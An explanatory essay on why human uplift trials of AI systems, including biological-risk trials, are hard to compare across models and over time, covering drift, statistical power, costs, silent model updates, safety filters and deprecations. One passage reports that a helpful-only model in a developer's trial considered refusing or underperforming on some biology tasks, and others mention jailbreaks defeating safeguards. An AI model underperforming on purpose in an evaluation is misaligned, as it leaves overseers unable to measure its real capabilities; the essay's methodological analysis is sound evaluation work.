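# Why human uplift studies of AI are hard to compare across models and over time

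## What an uplift study measures and what comparing two of them assumes

A human uplift study measures how access to an AI system changes what people can do. It is usually a randomized trial. Researchers randomly assign participants to a treatment group, which gets the AI, or a control group, which doesn't but often has ordinary internet access. Both groups attempt the same task, and uplift is the difference between their results, or the ratio of one to the other.

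Researchers have run uplift studies in biology, cybersecurity, software engineering, law and customer service, and AI developers and governments use them when deciding whether and how to release a model. The trials with the highest stakes test whether a model could help an amateur with something like a biological weapon. Each trial covers one model, but developers replace models within months. People deciding about the next model want to know whether it helps users more than the last one did. Comparing the two uplift figures to find out requires assumptions that researchers can't check with either trial.

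Two "uplift" figures may not describe the same kind of quantity, because organizations use the word in conflicting ways. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed standard with 33 guidelines, lists these uses. The research institute RAND applies the word to any gain in human performance from AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute used it to mean help for people who intend harm. OpenAI, which seldom uses the word, has used it for the change in a model's own performance from one version to the next, with no human participants. The standard itself avoids the term because AI's effect on performance can be zero or negative. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, call it a misnomer for the same reason, since some trials find no improvement.

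### Why random assignment works

A participant would get a score of $Y(1)$ with the AI and $Y(0)$ without it. The effect of the AI on her is $Y(1) - Y(0)$, which nobody can observe because she attempts the task either with the AI or without it. The statistician Paul Holland called this the "fundamental problem of causal inference", as Athey and Imbens (2016) recount in *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments*.

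A trial estimates the average effect, $E[Y(1)] - E[Y(0)]$, from two groups, rather than the effect on any individual. If participants could choose their own group, the keen and technically confident ones would probably pick the AI, and the difference between the groups would combine the effect of the AI with the effect of those traits. Random assignment removes this selection effect. Any trait that matters for the task, including traits nobody measured, then differs between the groups only by chance, so the control group's average can be used to estimate what the treatment group would have scored without the AI.

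*Methods in causal inference. Part 2* (Bulbulia, 2024) gives three conditions for the argument to hold: everyone in a group must receive the treatment that the protocol describes, the groups must be alike in whatever else affects the outcome, and every kind of participant must have had some chance of being in either group. Randomization satisfies the last two. The first requires that the AI stay the same throughout the trial and that the control group not use it, and neither is easy to guarantee with a commercial chatbot.

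Random assignment also doesn't make the participants representative of anyone else. *Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials* explains that to estimate an effect in a whole population, medical researchers would have to sample from it at random, but trials hardly ever do this and instead enroll the patients who turn up. Athey and Imbens add that trials on people normally require consent, and those who agree may differ from those who refuse. Bulbulia argues that an average effect means nothing until researchers specify which population it averages over.

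Methodologists group these concerns into three kinds of validity. A study has internal validity if the difference between its groups is the AI's effect on the participants. It has external validity if that effect also holds for other people, settings and times. It has construct validity if what the researchers provided, withheld and scored corresponds to what they meant to study. Good randomization protects internal validity, but a comparison between two trials depends heavily on external and construct validity.

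### Four inputs to one number

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers write down, before a trial starts, exactly which quantity they want to estimate. A complete statement names the treatment ($M$), the population ($P$), the comparator ($C$) and the outcome ($T$). Uplift is a function of these four inputs: $U = f(M, P, C, T)$.

- $M$ is the model and how participants reach it: the version, the interface, the tools attached to it, the safety filters.
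- $P$ is the participants, with their knowledge of the subject and their AI skill, meaning how well they can prompt an AI, judge its output and fit it into their work.
- $C$ is the control condition, which might be a library, a search engine or an older AI.
- $T$ is the task, including the time allowed and the way the graders score it.

Uplift is the treatment group's result minus the control group's result. The model under test affects only the treatment group, provided no one in the control group uses it, while the participants and the task affect both groups. The control condition usually affects both as well, because the treatment group tends to keep whatever resources the control group has. In an early RAND exercise on planning biological attacks, for instance, some teams had the internet and others had the internet plus a language model.

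*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at Amazon in which non-experts wrote attack plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. They used either a model or a conventional search engine, and specialists graded the plans without knowing which. The definition of "non-expert" varied by domain. Participants in the chemical scenarios needed at least one college-level course in or near chemistry but could not have finished a degree in it, while the nuclear scenarios had no minimum. The team also measured two kinds of uplift. Generative uplift compares people who planned with the model from the start with people who planned without it. Revisionist uplift compares one group's plans before and after its members got the model and could revise. The trial therefore produced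 several uplift estimates for one pre-release model, and the team confirmed a material effect only in the radiological domain.

Gupta and colleagues complain that earlier evaluations differ in inputs other than the model: how they define a non-expert, which threats they cover, what the control group may use, how graders score and what counts as a material effect. *Principles and Guidelines* concludes that one trial provides evidence about "a specific configuration" and suggests reporting the result in this form: in this population and task, assignment to this AI caused this change in this outcome, compared with this alternative, over this period. Many headline figures would seem less applicable to other settings if reports included all these details.

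### One observed change, several possible causes

Suppose a team runs a trial in which 20% of the control group and 40% of the AI group complete a task. Suppose a second team later tests a newer model, and 35% of the control group and 50% of the AI group succeed. Uplift has fallen from 20 percentage points to 15, and as a ratio from 2.0 to 1.43, even though the AI group did better in the second trial. Uplift fell because the control group's success rate rose by 15 points while the AI group's rose by 10.

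The new model cannot explain the control group's gain, because the control group did not have it. The second team may have recruited people who knew more, the search engine may have begun to answer questions with AI-written text, the task may have been easier, or the graders may have been more lenient. Any of these changes would probably have affected the AI group's score too, by an amount that nobody measured, so the AI group's 10-point gain cannot simply be attributed to the new model. Under the second study's conditions, the old model might also have reached 50%, in which case the new model added nothing, or it might have reached only 38%, in which case the new model added 12 points. The four published percentages are equally consistent with both possibilities. This problem is called drift, which means any change between two studies, other than the change of model, that alters the measured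 uplift.

The choice between difference and ratio complicates matters further. In the example both went down, but had 60% of the second AI group succeeded, the difference would have risen from 20 to 25 points while the ratio fell from 2.0 to 1.71. One reader could announce that uplift had grown and another that it had shrunk, from the same data. This is a general property of effect sizes. When two factors both influence an outcome, the effect of one will vary with the other on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale or both, as *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* notes. Once the control group's success rate moves, an AI with any effect at all cannot show the same difference and the same ratio as before. (Odds ratios are a third option and need not agree with either.)

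Whether relative or absolute uplift matters more depends on the decision. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that states and other well-equipped groups may get less relative uplift because they are already capable, but that a modest improvement for them could matter more in absolute terms. The review also warns against directly comparing existing estimates of biological uplift, because they come from work as different as written tests and controlled laboratory procedures.

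Two uplift figures can also differ by chance, not only because of the four inputs. If each group in both invented trials had 60 people, the 95% margin of error would be about 16 points either way for the first uplift figure and about 17 for the second. The change between them, a fall of 5 points, would have a margin of roughly 24 points. That result would be consistent with a real drop, no change or a sizeable rise, even if the second team had copied every detail of the first trial.

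### Why the credit depends on the order

Suppose the two invented studies had samples large enough to make chance negligible, and differed only in the model and the participants, who knew the subject better and had more practice with AI in the second study. Suppose also that someone had tested each model with the other study's type of participants.

| | Control group | AI group | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
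| Old model, old participants | 20% | 40% | 20 points |
| New model, old participants | 20% | 44% | 24 points |
| Old model, new participants | 35% | 38% | 3 points |
| New model, new participants | 35% | 50% | 15 points |

The new model's contribution to the overall change of −5 depends on whether the model or the participants change first. Swapping the model first raises uplift from 20 to 24, so the model contributes +4 and the change of participants then contributes −9. Swapping the participants first lowers uplift from 20 to 3, so the participants contribute −17 and the model then contributes +12. Both calculations are valid and total −5, but they divide it differently because the inputs interact. In this example, the new model adds little uplift for beginners, who cannot make much use of its better answers, and much more for people who can.

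Economists have long faced this problem when splitting wage gaps into their causes. Naszodi (2021), in *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think*, illustrates it with instant coffee. The drink needs both powder and water, but a step-by-step account attributes it to whichever was added second. Naszodi prefers to report the joint effect separately. In the table, that would mean +4 for the model alone, −17 for the participants alone and +8 for their joint effect. In census data on Romanian couples, she found that counting the joint effect as part of one factor's contribution changed that contribution from negative to positive.

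Real AI data show the same thing. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) found that people who tried to reproduce a picture came closer with the image generator DALL-E 3 than with DALL-E 2, by 0.0164 on a similarity score. They ran the prompts written for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 3 and attributed 51% of the gain to the model. Their figures can also be used to calculate the split in the reverse order. The prompts written for DALL-E 3 improved DALL-E 2's pictures by only 0.0020, which they could not distinguish from zero, so this order would attribute 88% of the gain to the model.

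One fair way to split the credit is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages each input's contribution over every possible order of changing the inputs. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) applies it to bank forecasts, where analysts must explain why one run differs from the last. In the table, it would give the model +8 and the participants −13. With four inputs, the calculation needs a result for each of the 16 combinations of old and new. A bank can get these by rerunning its software, but an uplift study needs another group of people for each missing combination, and two published trials supply only two of the 16.

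A reader who treats the change in uplift as the effect of the new model assumes either that the participants, control condition and task stayed the same, or that they changed without affecting uplift. The second assumption can be reasonable. Athey and Imbens point to seven randomized trials of microfinance programmes with remarkably consistent results across settings. They trace most doubts about external validity to effects that differ between people and places, so results from different trials compare well where effects hardly differ. But it took seven trials to learn that about microfinance, and those trials studied roughly the same intervention, whereas AI researchers expect the intervention itself to change.

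### What practitioners report

The best evidence on whether these assumptions hold in practice comes from an interview study by Paskov and colleagues. They approached 53 people who had experience running uplift studies on language models and interviewed 16 of them in July and August 2025, usually scheduling an hour for each. Two team members independently coded each transcript, and the team then grouped the difficulties interviewees described by the kind of validity each threatens.

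The conversations covered 16 separate studies, 15 of them randomized. Six dealt with biology or biological risk, and seven aimed in some way to assess worst-case misuse by an attacker. Sample sizes ran from under 20 to nearly 5,000, with only three studies above 1,000. The median was 110, so the invented trials, with 120 people each, are slightly larger than typical. Most teams recruited whoever they could reach through partner organizations, social media or direct approaches. Nine studies were public and four were under review. The remaining three will probably never be released, for proprietary or security reasons.

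Paskov and colleagues find that the methods of randomized trials are sound, but that what the trials study keeps changing. AI systems change, sometimes in the middle of a trial. Users become more proficient. The tools available to a control group improve, and so does the reference baseline, which is meant to stay fixed so that people can compare uplift across studies or years. Paskov and colleagues argue that these changes strain all three kinds of validity, and they class comparison over time and across models as a problem of external validity. They recommend that policymakers rely on several studies that reach similar conclusions through different designs, rather than on any single result.

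*RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* draws on interviews with only 16 people, ten of whom had worked on just one uplift study. Only one of the 16 came from an AI company, although companies run many of the trials that matter for release decisions. RAND issued the study as a working paper in a series that does not require formal peer review. The interviews are good evidence of which problems people run into, but they don't measure how many percentage points each problem adds to or takes away from a study's result.

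A researcher identified only as Expert A complained that people conflate two questions. The first is "how good are people at using AIs for this task right now?" The second is how well they would perform with the same model if it were released and they then had several years to get better at using AI. Safety teams often want the answer to the second question, but a trial run before release, on people who are new to the model, measures how well people use it now.

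Of the four inputs, only the participants' AI skill changes between Expert A's two questions, while the model, the control condition and the task stay the same. In the first invented trial, the success rate was 20% in the control group and 40% with the AI. If two years of practice raised the AI group's rate to 55% and did nothing for people working without the AI, the same model's uplift would be 20 points at release and 35 after practice. A developer with a limit of 30 points would release the model based on the first figure and hold it back based on the second. If another team tested a newer model on practised users two years later and reported 35 points, the newer model might have contributed none of the increase.

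## Why a study is not simply rerun when a new model appears

One remedy would be to repeat the old trial with the new model and keep everything else the same. Developers routinely do this with automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that software gives to a model and scores. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026), an automated test of decision-making in eight language models, took 16,564 model calls, which ran for about 9.3 hours on consumer hardware and cost $5.35. Adding a ninth model would take about 2,000 more calls, and the original eight cost between 3 cents and $2.72 each. This was a small test of mostly cheap models, but a larger benchmark can be rerun in the same way.

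Researchers can't simply rerun a human uplift study when a new model appears. Expert O, a university researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed, described reviewers asking why a team hadn't also tried "model X or Y." "You'd have to recruit a new group of participants," Expert O explained. The team would also have to pay, train and supervise the new group, grade its work and get ethics approval for the new round.

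### What a trial costs

The cost of rerunning a study depends mostly on the task. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) recruited 393 participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Some earned $4 for about 20 minutes, and the others earned $8 for about 40 minutes. Their pay came to about $2,400 in total. A well-funded team could afford to repeat a study like this for every major model release.

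Trials of dangerous capabilities cost far more. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial of GPT-4 with 50 biology experts with PhDs and 50 students. OpenAI vetted the participants and supervised them in live sessions of up to five hours. Each participant completed five tasks, which produced 500 written answers. A specialist with a PhD in virology scored the answers on three scales, and a second specialist checked the scores. OpenAI limited the trial to 100 participants because of cost, time and the risk of spreading dangerous knowledge.

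Practical laboratory work takes even longer. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 beginners attempted laboratory tasks that model the steps for producing a virus. The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 and offered 39 four-hour sessions. Participants attended an average of 37 sessions each, or about 22,600 hours in total. At an assumed $15 an hour, their pay alone would be about $340,000. The team also needed a fully equipped biosafety laboratory, safety training for everyone, and laptops and a network that blocked AI for the control group. An independent statistician assigned participants to groups, and two couriers carried samples to the graders so that the graders wouldn't know which group had produced each sample.

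In professional fields, the participants' time may be the main expense. Expert E told Paskov and colleagues that a study of AI in legal work had recruited law students because practising lawyers cost too much. Expert N mentioned a cybersecurity study that runs for three months.

### Why the same people can't return

Bringing the same people back for each new model would save some of this money, but participants in a trial of beginners are no longer beginners when it ends. Hong and colleagues excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main laboratory techniques. Someone who attended all 39 sessions would have spent 156 hours in the laboratory and would probably be excluded from a repeat of the trial.

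Measured uplift can change when people repeat a task with the same model. In a small pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory tried to insert a gene into bacteria so that the bacteria would make proinsulin, the precursor of insulin. The task took three days. Five participants had only the internet, and five also had OpenAI's model o1. On the first attempt, one person in the control group and three in the AI group completed all three days. Those who had failed could then try again, and the totals rose to three and four, reducing uplift from 40 percentage points to 20.

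Practice wasn't the only reason for the improvement, because an expert had briefly advised people who were stuck. The result is also imprecise, since each person in a group of five counts for 20 percentage points. Even so, if the team had used a newer model for the second attempt, the fall in uplift would have looked like a difference between the models.

Returning participants could instead get new tasks, but then both the task and the model would have changed, and general laboratory skills would still carry over. People may even improve within a single session, so OpenAI gave each participant the five tasks in a random order.

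### How far results lag behind models

Romero-Severson and colleagues estimate that designing a trial, getting it approved, running it and interpreting the results could take "weeks to months", and conclude that such trials aren't viable for every new release. Los Alamos National Laboratory had announced the team's own study as an evaluation of multimodal models, which handle images and speech as well as text. In early runs, volunteers found the multimodal interface distracting, and the model often referred to red buttons that the equipment didn't have. The team switched to o1 for the final version.

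The research organization Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of model capability. GPT-4 led that index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and no later model has led for much more than three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. The laboratory sessions in Hong and colleagues' trial ran longer than that, at eight weeks.

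Analysis and publication add to the delay. Hong and colleagues finished collecting data on 22 August 2025, and their paper is dated 18 February 2026, 180 days later. In that time, the three companies whose models they had tested released Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, among others. Some delay in this field is deliberate. An advisory board had to consider the risks of publishing Hong and colleagues' paper before authorizing it. The Los Alamos paper is dated 15 December 2025. By then, OpenAI had followed o1 with o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and, four days earlier, GPT-5.2.

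Slow trials used to be less of a problem. GPT-4 was still at the top of Epoch's index when OpenAI published its trial of the model, about ten months after releasing it.

The seven-week figure probably exaggerates how quickly a trial's results go out of date. People keep using a model after it loses first place, and the gap between leading models can be small. Epoch gives GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026, a score of 161.3 and Claude Fable 5, released in June, 161.0. But over the time it takes to run and publish a trial, the gap becomes substantial. OpenAI's o3, one of the strongest models available to Hong and colleagues' participants when the trial began, scores 147.1. GPT-5.3 Codex, released two weeks before the paper's date, scores 155.9, and Epoch's uncertainty ranges for the two don't overlap.

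Publication delays mainly affect outsiders, because a developer that runs its own trial can act on the result as soon as the analysis is finished. The developer still has to wait for recruitment, the sessions and the grading.

### How many people a comparison needs

Even a team that could recruit quickly might be unable to recruit enough people. Researchers usually choose a sample size that gives them an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a given size (80% power), while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm when no difference exists (5% significance). If the outcome is success or failure, the standard formula for the number of people in each of two groups is

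$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the success rates the researchers expect. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The square brackets contain the chance variation in the two groups. The denominator is the square of the difference, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of people.

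Suppose 5% of people succeed at a task with the internet alone, 17% with an old model and 20% with a new one. Distinguishing 5% from 17% requires 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.1411) / 0.12², or about 103 people per group. Distinguishing 17% from 20% requires 7.84 × (0.1411 + 0.16) / 0.03², or about 2,620 per group. The second difference is a quarter as large, which multiplies the required group size by 16, and the rest of the increase comes from greater chance variation at the higher success rates.

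The figure of 2,620 people per group applies to a single trial in which one group gets the old model and the other gets the new one. Comparing the uplifts from two separate trials takes more people. The change in uplift is the new trial's difference minus the old trial's difference, so it depends on four success rates, each with its own sampling error. Because the four groups contain different people, the variances of these rates (the squares of their standard errors) add up even though the rates are subtracted. The square brackets in the formula then hold four terms, and detecting the same 3-point improvement takes about 3,450 people in each of the four groups.

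| What the researchers want to detect | Expected results | People per group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift from the old model | 5% against 17% | 103 | 206 |
| New model against old, in one trial | 17% against 20% | 2,620 | 5,240 |
| Change in uplift between two trials | 12 points against 15 | 3,450 | 13,800 |

Paying 13,800 participants $4 each for a 20-minute online task would cost about $55,000. The laboratory trial would take almost 14 years to test that many people at a rate of 153 every eight weeks.

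The third row also assumes that the researchers can choose the size of both trials, but the first is usually already over. If the first trial had 103 people per group, enough to detect its own 12-point uplift, the standard error of that uplift would be about 4.3 points. For an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point change, the whole comparison would need a standard error of about 1.1 points. No second trial could achieve this, however large, because the comparison's standard error can't be smaller than the first trial's. If the second trial also had 103 people per group and the control group again scored 5%, the new model would have to raise the AI group's success rate from 17% to about 36% for the researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

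All these figures also assume that there is no drift, which recruiting more people would not reduce.

Most real trials are too small for such comparisons. A trial of the median size that Paskov and colleagues found has 55 people per group. If 20% of the control group succeeded, about 44% of the AI group would have to succeed for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the uplift. OpenAI's trial split its 50 experts and its 50 students separately into groups of 25. Under the same assumptions, the AI group in each cohort would have to reach about 56%. OpenAI acknowledged that its trial could detect only very large effects.

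Researchers also have to guess the success rates before the trial starts. Hong and colleagues ran simulations based on pilot work, which suggested that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core sequence of tasks. With a one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement, and 90% power, they needed about 75 people per group. In the trial, only 5 of the 76 people in the control group (6.6%) completed the sequence. By the standard formula, detecting a doubling of that rate would take about 317 people per group, roughly four times as many as they had. A team planning the next trial could use the observed rate but would still have to guess how much a new model helps.

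Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that statistical tests are the wrong goal for uplift studies, because participants vary too much and success is too hard to measure. They would rather record in detail where people go wrong and how the AI changes what they do. A study of ten people can reveal much of this, as it did with the red buttons. But a developer that wants to know whether its new model helps beginners more than the last one needs a reliable estimate of the difference, which detailed observations of a few people can't provide.

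### The $10,000 study

*Cyborg evals* proposes a cheaper design for software engineering, which compares engineers using the current generation of AI with engineers using the next. It calls such studies "relatively easy and cheap". Nobody has to work without AI, and the study needs two groups rather than four. Advocates of the design estimate a cost of roughly $10,000 for each new model, or $200 an hour for 50 tasks that take an engineer with AI an hour each on average.

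The $10,000 covers one engineer attempting each task once with the new model, but the researchers also need times for the old model. If they reuse times from an earlier round, they have to assume that engineers haven't changed since then. If they collect new times, they need different engineers, because anyone who has already done a task will be faster the second time. That doubles the cost to $20,000. The advocates accept that each task may need two or three engineers per model, which would raise the cost to between $40,000 and $60,000. They also expect to need new tasks every few months, and say that testing specialists in fields such as cybersecurity could cost ten times as much.

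The estimate depends heavily on the tasks being short. *Cyborg evals* notes that extending the task set of METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, would now require tasks that take 8 to 30 hours. It adds that people willing to do them are hard and expensive to find. At $200 an hour, one attempt at each of 50 such tasks would cost between $80,000 and $300,000.

A study with 50 tasks is also imprecise. Suppose an engineer one standard deviation slower than typical takes twice as long on a task, and a different engineer attempts each task with each model. The study would then have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement only if the new model made engineers about 1.5 times as fast. Detecting a model that made them 1.2 times as fast would take about 227 tasks, which at an hour each would cost about $90,000 for the two models.

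## How the AI under test changes during and between studies

A sample-size formula treats the old model and the new one as two fixed things, each with its own success rate. The treatment group in a real trial gets a bundle of parts, and the developer can change most of them without changing the product's name. "Access to the model" usually includes:

- a version of the model, meaning one set of weights (the numbers a model learns in training), along with whatever refusals it learned
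- system instructions, which the developer adds to every conversation and which users normally don't see
- safety filters, separate programs that check requests and can block them or pass them to another model
- tools, such as web search or the ability to run code
- an interface, which can get in people's way, as the multimodal one did at Los Alamos
- settings and limits, such as how long the model reasons before it answers and how many messages a user can send

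Some studies also let participants choose among several models. Participants in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial could use models from three companies, so the measured uplift depends on all of those models and on which ones participants chose.

A change in any of these parts can change uplift. Suppose 20% of people succeed at a task without the AI and 40% succeed with it, and the developer then adds a filter that can block an answer the task depends on. If the filter blocks that answer for half of the treatment group, and those people do no better than the control group, the treatment group's success rate falls to 30%. Uplift falls from 20 percentage points to 10, although the model's weights and displayed name are the same.

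### Three changes to Claude Code

Chen, Zaharia and Zou drew attention to changes in ChatGPT's behaviour in 2023. More recently, on 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort of Claude Code, its programming assistant, from high to medium to reduce delays, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*. Users complained that the product felt less intelligent, and the company reversed the change on 7 April. On 26 March it changed how Claude Code stores earlier work, which introduced a bug that it fixed on 10 April. On 16 April it added a system instruction to be less wordy. Combined with other changes to the instructions, this made the code worse, and Anthropic removed it four days later. On 23 April the company reset every subscriber's usage limits, which gave more usage to anyone who had nearly run out.

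According to Anthropic, none of the three faults affected its API, which other people's software uses to send requests to a model. Two teams testing Opus 4.6 in late March, one through the API and the other through Claude Code, would therefore have given their participants different treatments under the same model name.

Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but at first found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. Its own tests missed all three faults. InfoQ (2026) reports that staff used different builds from the public and that the tests were too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality from the new instructions. An uplift trial would probably miss such faults too, since detecting a fall in participants' success rate from 20% to 17% would take about 2,620 people per group.

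Detailed logs can reveal changes in a model's behaviour that success rates may miss. Stella Laurenzo, a Claude Code user, analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls (occasions when the model used a tool). She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm everything she claimed, but it fits the symptoms she reported. Uplift trials produce the same kind of logs, so researchers can look for similar shifts in their own data.

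### Updates in the middle of a trial

Expert N told Paskov and colleagues that publicly available models would run code and install Python tools when the expert's team began designing its experiment. The team later got "a lot more refusals from the same exact model" and could no longer access the earlier version. Expert N warned that researchers who didn't know about such an update during a three-month study would be "comparing apples and oranges."

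How much an update harms a trial depends on which participants it reaches. Suppose refusals increase for everyone halfway through a trial, and uplift falls from 20 points to 10. If the team spreads both groups' sessions evenly over the period, the trial will report about 15 points. The comparison between the groups is still fair, and Paskov and colleagues accept that a trial may remain internally valid after such an update. But the 15 points is an average across two versions of the AI, neither of which has that uplift. If the update had come a quarter of the way through, the same trial would have reported 12.5.

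An update that reaches only some participants can bias comparisons between groups. Suppose a team tests experts in June and students in July, and an update on 1 July makes the AI refuse more requests. The students therefore use a more restrictive version than the experts. If the experts show an uplift of 20 points and the students 10, the team could wrongly conclude that experts benefit twice as much from the same AI. Testing experts and students in a random order over both months would prevent this mistake.

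Random scheduling wouldn't guarantee that everyone has the same version on a given day. Anthropic said that each change to Claude Code affected "a different slice of traffic on a different schedule". The bug of 26 March appeared only in stale sessions, so it would probably have affected participants who left their work and came back more than those who worked straight through. Anthropic now plans to release changes gradually and watch them for a while before extending them. That should catch more faults, but it also makes participants in the same trial more likely to have different versions at the same time.

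Short studies, such as OpenAI's biology trial, run less risk than one that lasts for weeks, such as Hong and colleagues' trial.

### Versions without refusals

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests. A participant asked to plan a biological attack with a public model would run into refusals for much of the trial, and the result would largely measure how well the refusals worked. Someone who later found a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the safeguards, could get far more help than the trial had measured. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, lists testing only with safeguards on among the known faults of published evaluations, because it can make a model look less dangerous than it is.

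Some safety studies therefore use a "helpful-only" version, which has no safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released only to selected partners, describes uplift trials on such a version. Because the trials take longer than automated tests, Anthropic ran them on a snapshot from earlier in training, with search and research tools added. It compared that snapshot with the released model on automated tests and judged their dangerous capabilities to be similar.

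For a more capable model released in June 2026, Anthropic again tested an earlier helpful-only version, but this time did not directly compare its performance with the final model's. Anthropic expects the two to be broadly similar. In one of these trials, seven chemists had the model and three had only the internet. On a small share of the biology tasks, the helpful-only version considered refusing or underperforming even though its safeguards had been removed. Anthropic doubts that this significantly affected its conclusions.

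Anthropic released one model under two names, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same weights, according to its *System Card* (2026). Mythos 5 is for vetted partners, while Fable 5 is for the public and has extra filters for biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and some kinds of AI development. When a biology question triggers a filter, what happens next depends on how the user accesses the model.

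| Version and route | What happens to the question |
|---|---|
| Helpful-only version, in Anthropic's trials | The model answers it |
| Mythos 5, for users with approved access for biology | The model answers it |
| Fable 5, in the web, desktop or mobile app | An older model, Opus 4.8 at release, answers it, and the app tells the user |
| Fable 5, through the API with default settings | The filter blocks it and gives a reason |
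| Fable 5, through the API with fallback switched on | A designated fallback model answers it |

A trial of Fable 5 on dangerous biology tasks would largely measure the uplift from Opus 4.8, or from no model. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, Fable 5 does about as well as Opus 4.8 because the filters pass so many requests to Opus 4.8. The trials of the helpful-only version instead measure roughly what someone could do after stealing the weights or defeating every safeguard.

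Comparing a helpful-only version of one model with the public version of another can make the more capable model look less capable. Suppose 20% of people succeed with the internet alone, 40% with a helpful-only version of one model, and 32% with the public version of its successor. Uplift appears to have fallen from 20 percentage points to 12, but the successor could still be much more capable if its filters reduced uplift by more than 8 points.

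The same problem can arise within a single trial. In its virology trial, Anthropic says the Mythos Preview group used a helpful-only model but doesn't say the same of the Opus 4.6 group. If Opus 4.6 still refused some requests, part of any gap between the groups would come from the refusals.

Filters also change faster than models. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is dated 9 June 2026, and by 11 June the company had changed the filter for AI development so that flagged requests went to an Opus model. It had also chosen broad filters so it could launch sooner, and planned to make them more precise afterwards. In the apps, flagged questions go to the most recent Opus model, so each new Opus changes the answers Fable 5 users get on those topics, even if Fable 5 itself doesn't change.

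### What snapshots, identifiers and research access fix

The usual remedy is a model snapshot, an identified version that doesn't change while it remains available. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the company does not update the weights behind a model ID and gives an updated model a new ID. Some older models also have a short alias, and researchers who use it could get a different snapshot partway through a study. The alias "claude-sonnet-4-5" points to the latest dated snapshot of that model, while "claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929" always refers to the same one. From the 4.6 generation on, IDs have no date but are still fixed.

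A model snapshot mainly fixes the weights. Anthropic warns that the request router, the safety filters and the software that selects each word can all change while the model ID stays the same, and that this occasionally produces minor differences in behaviour. A change to a biology filter could be minor for most customers but matter a great deal in a biology trial. A snapshot also can't hold web search results constant, because the web changes.

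Researchers who use the API can write their own system instructions, build their own interface and keep both the same from one trial to the next, but their participants then aren't using the same product as the public. Some settings are also beyond the researchers' control. For example, temperature, which controls how random a model's wording is, can't be changed from its default in Claude 4.7 and later models. A team that chose a different temperature for an older model therefore can't use the same setting with a newer one.

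Version identifiers let researchers notice and report changes to an AI system. Paskov and colleagues call for identifiers that cover the whole system's configuration as well as the model. Only the developer can supply these, since outsiders can't see when it edits a filter or a hidden instruction. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report the exact version they tested and the safeguards that were active. They wrote these rules for automated benchmarks, but an uplift trial needs the same information. Without a complete identifier, a team can send the model the same test questions every day and watch for changes in the answers, although small changes will be hard to distinguish from the model's ordinary randomness.

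Guaranteed research access, in which a provider promises to keep a version unchanged for the length of a study, would help most. The provider could also offer sensitive versions through a secure research environment instead of releasing them. The developer, any cloud company that hosts the model and the researchers would have to agree before the trial starts. Paskov and colleagues caution that such arrangements may be hard to negotiate or sustain. Independent researchers have little bargaining power, especially when they want a helpful-only version that the developer doesn't sell.

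### When a provider withdraws a model

Researchers can compare a new model with an old one on the same kind of participants only while the old model is available. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises customers at least 60 days' notice before the company retires a public model, after which requests to it fail. The notices issued between February and September 2026 gave 60 to 62 days. That is only slightly longer than the eight weeks of laboratory sessions in Hong and colleagues' trial, which leaves almost no time to recruit participants.

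Researchers can plan around a model's earliest possible retirement date, which Anthropic publishes in advance and usually sets about a year after release. An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gave 5 August 2026 as the earliest date for Opus 4.1, and the company retired the model that day, exactly a year after the date in its ID. But uplift studies take a long time to publish. By August 2026, about six months after Hong and colleagues published their paper, Anthropic had retired every model it was offering when they finished collecting data.

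OpenAI also withdraws snapshots, and it stops accepting requests for a model through the standard API after the model's shutdown date. *Deprecation notice*, a post on OpenAI's community forum that relays an email from the company, lists several dated snapshots due for shutdown on 23 July 2026. One is a version of GPT-4o with web search, so a team that had used it would lose both the model and the search tool.

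A model retired on one platform may still be available on another. Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, for example, set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they operate. Researchers can also keep running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, for as long as they like.

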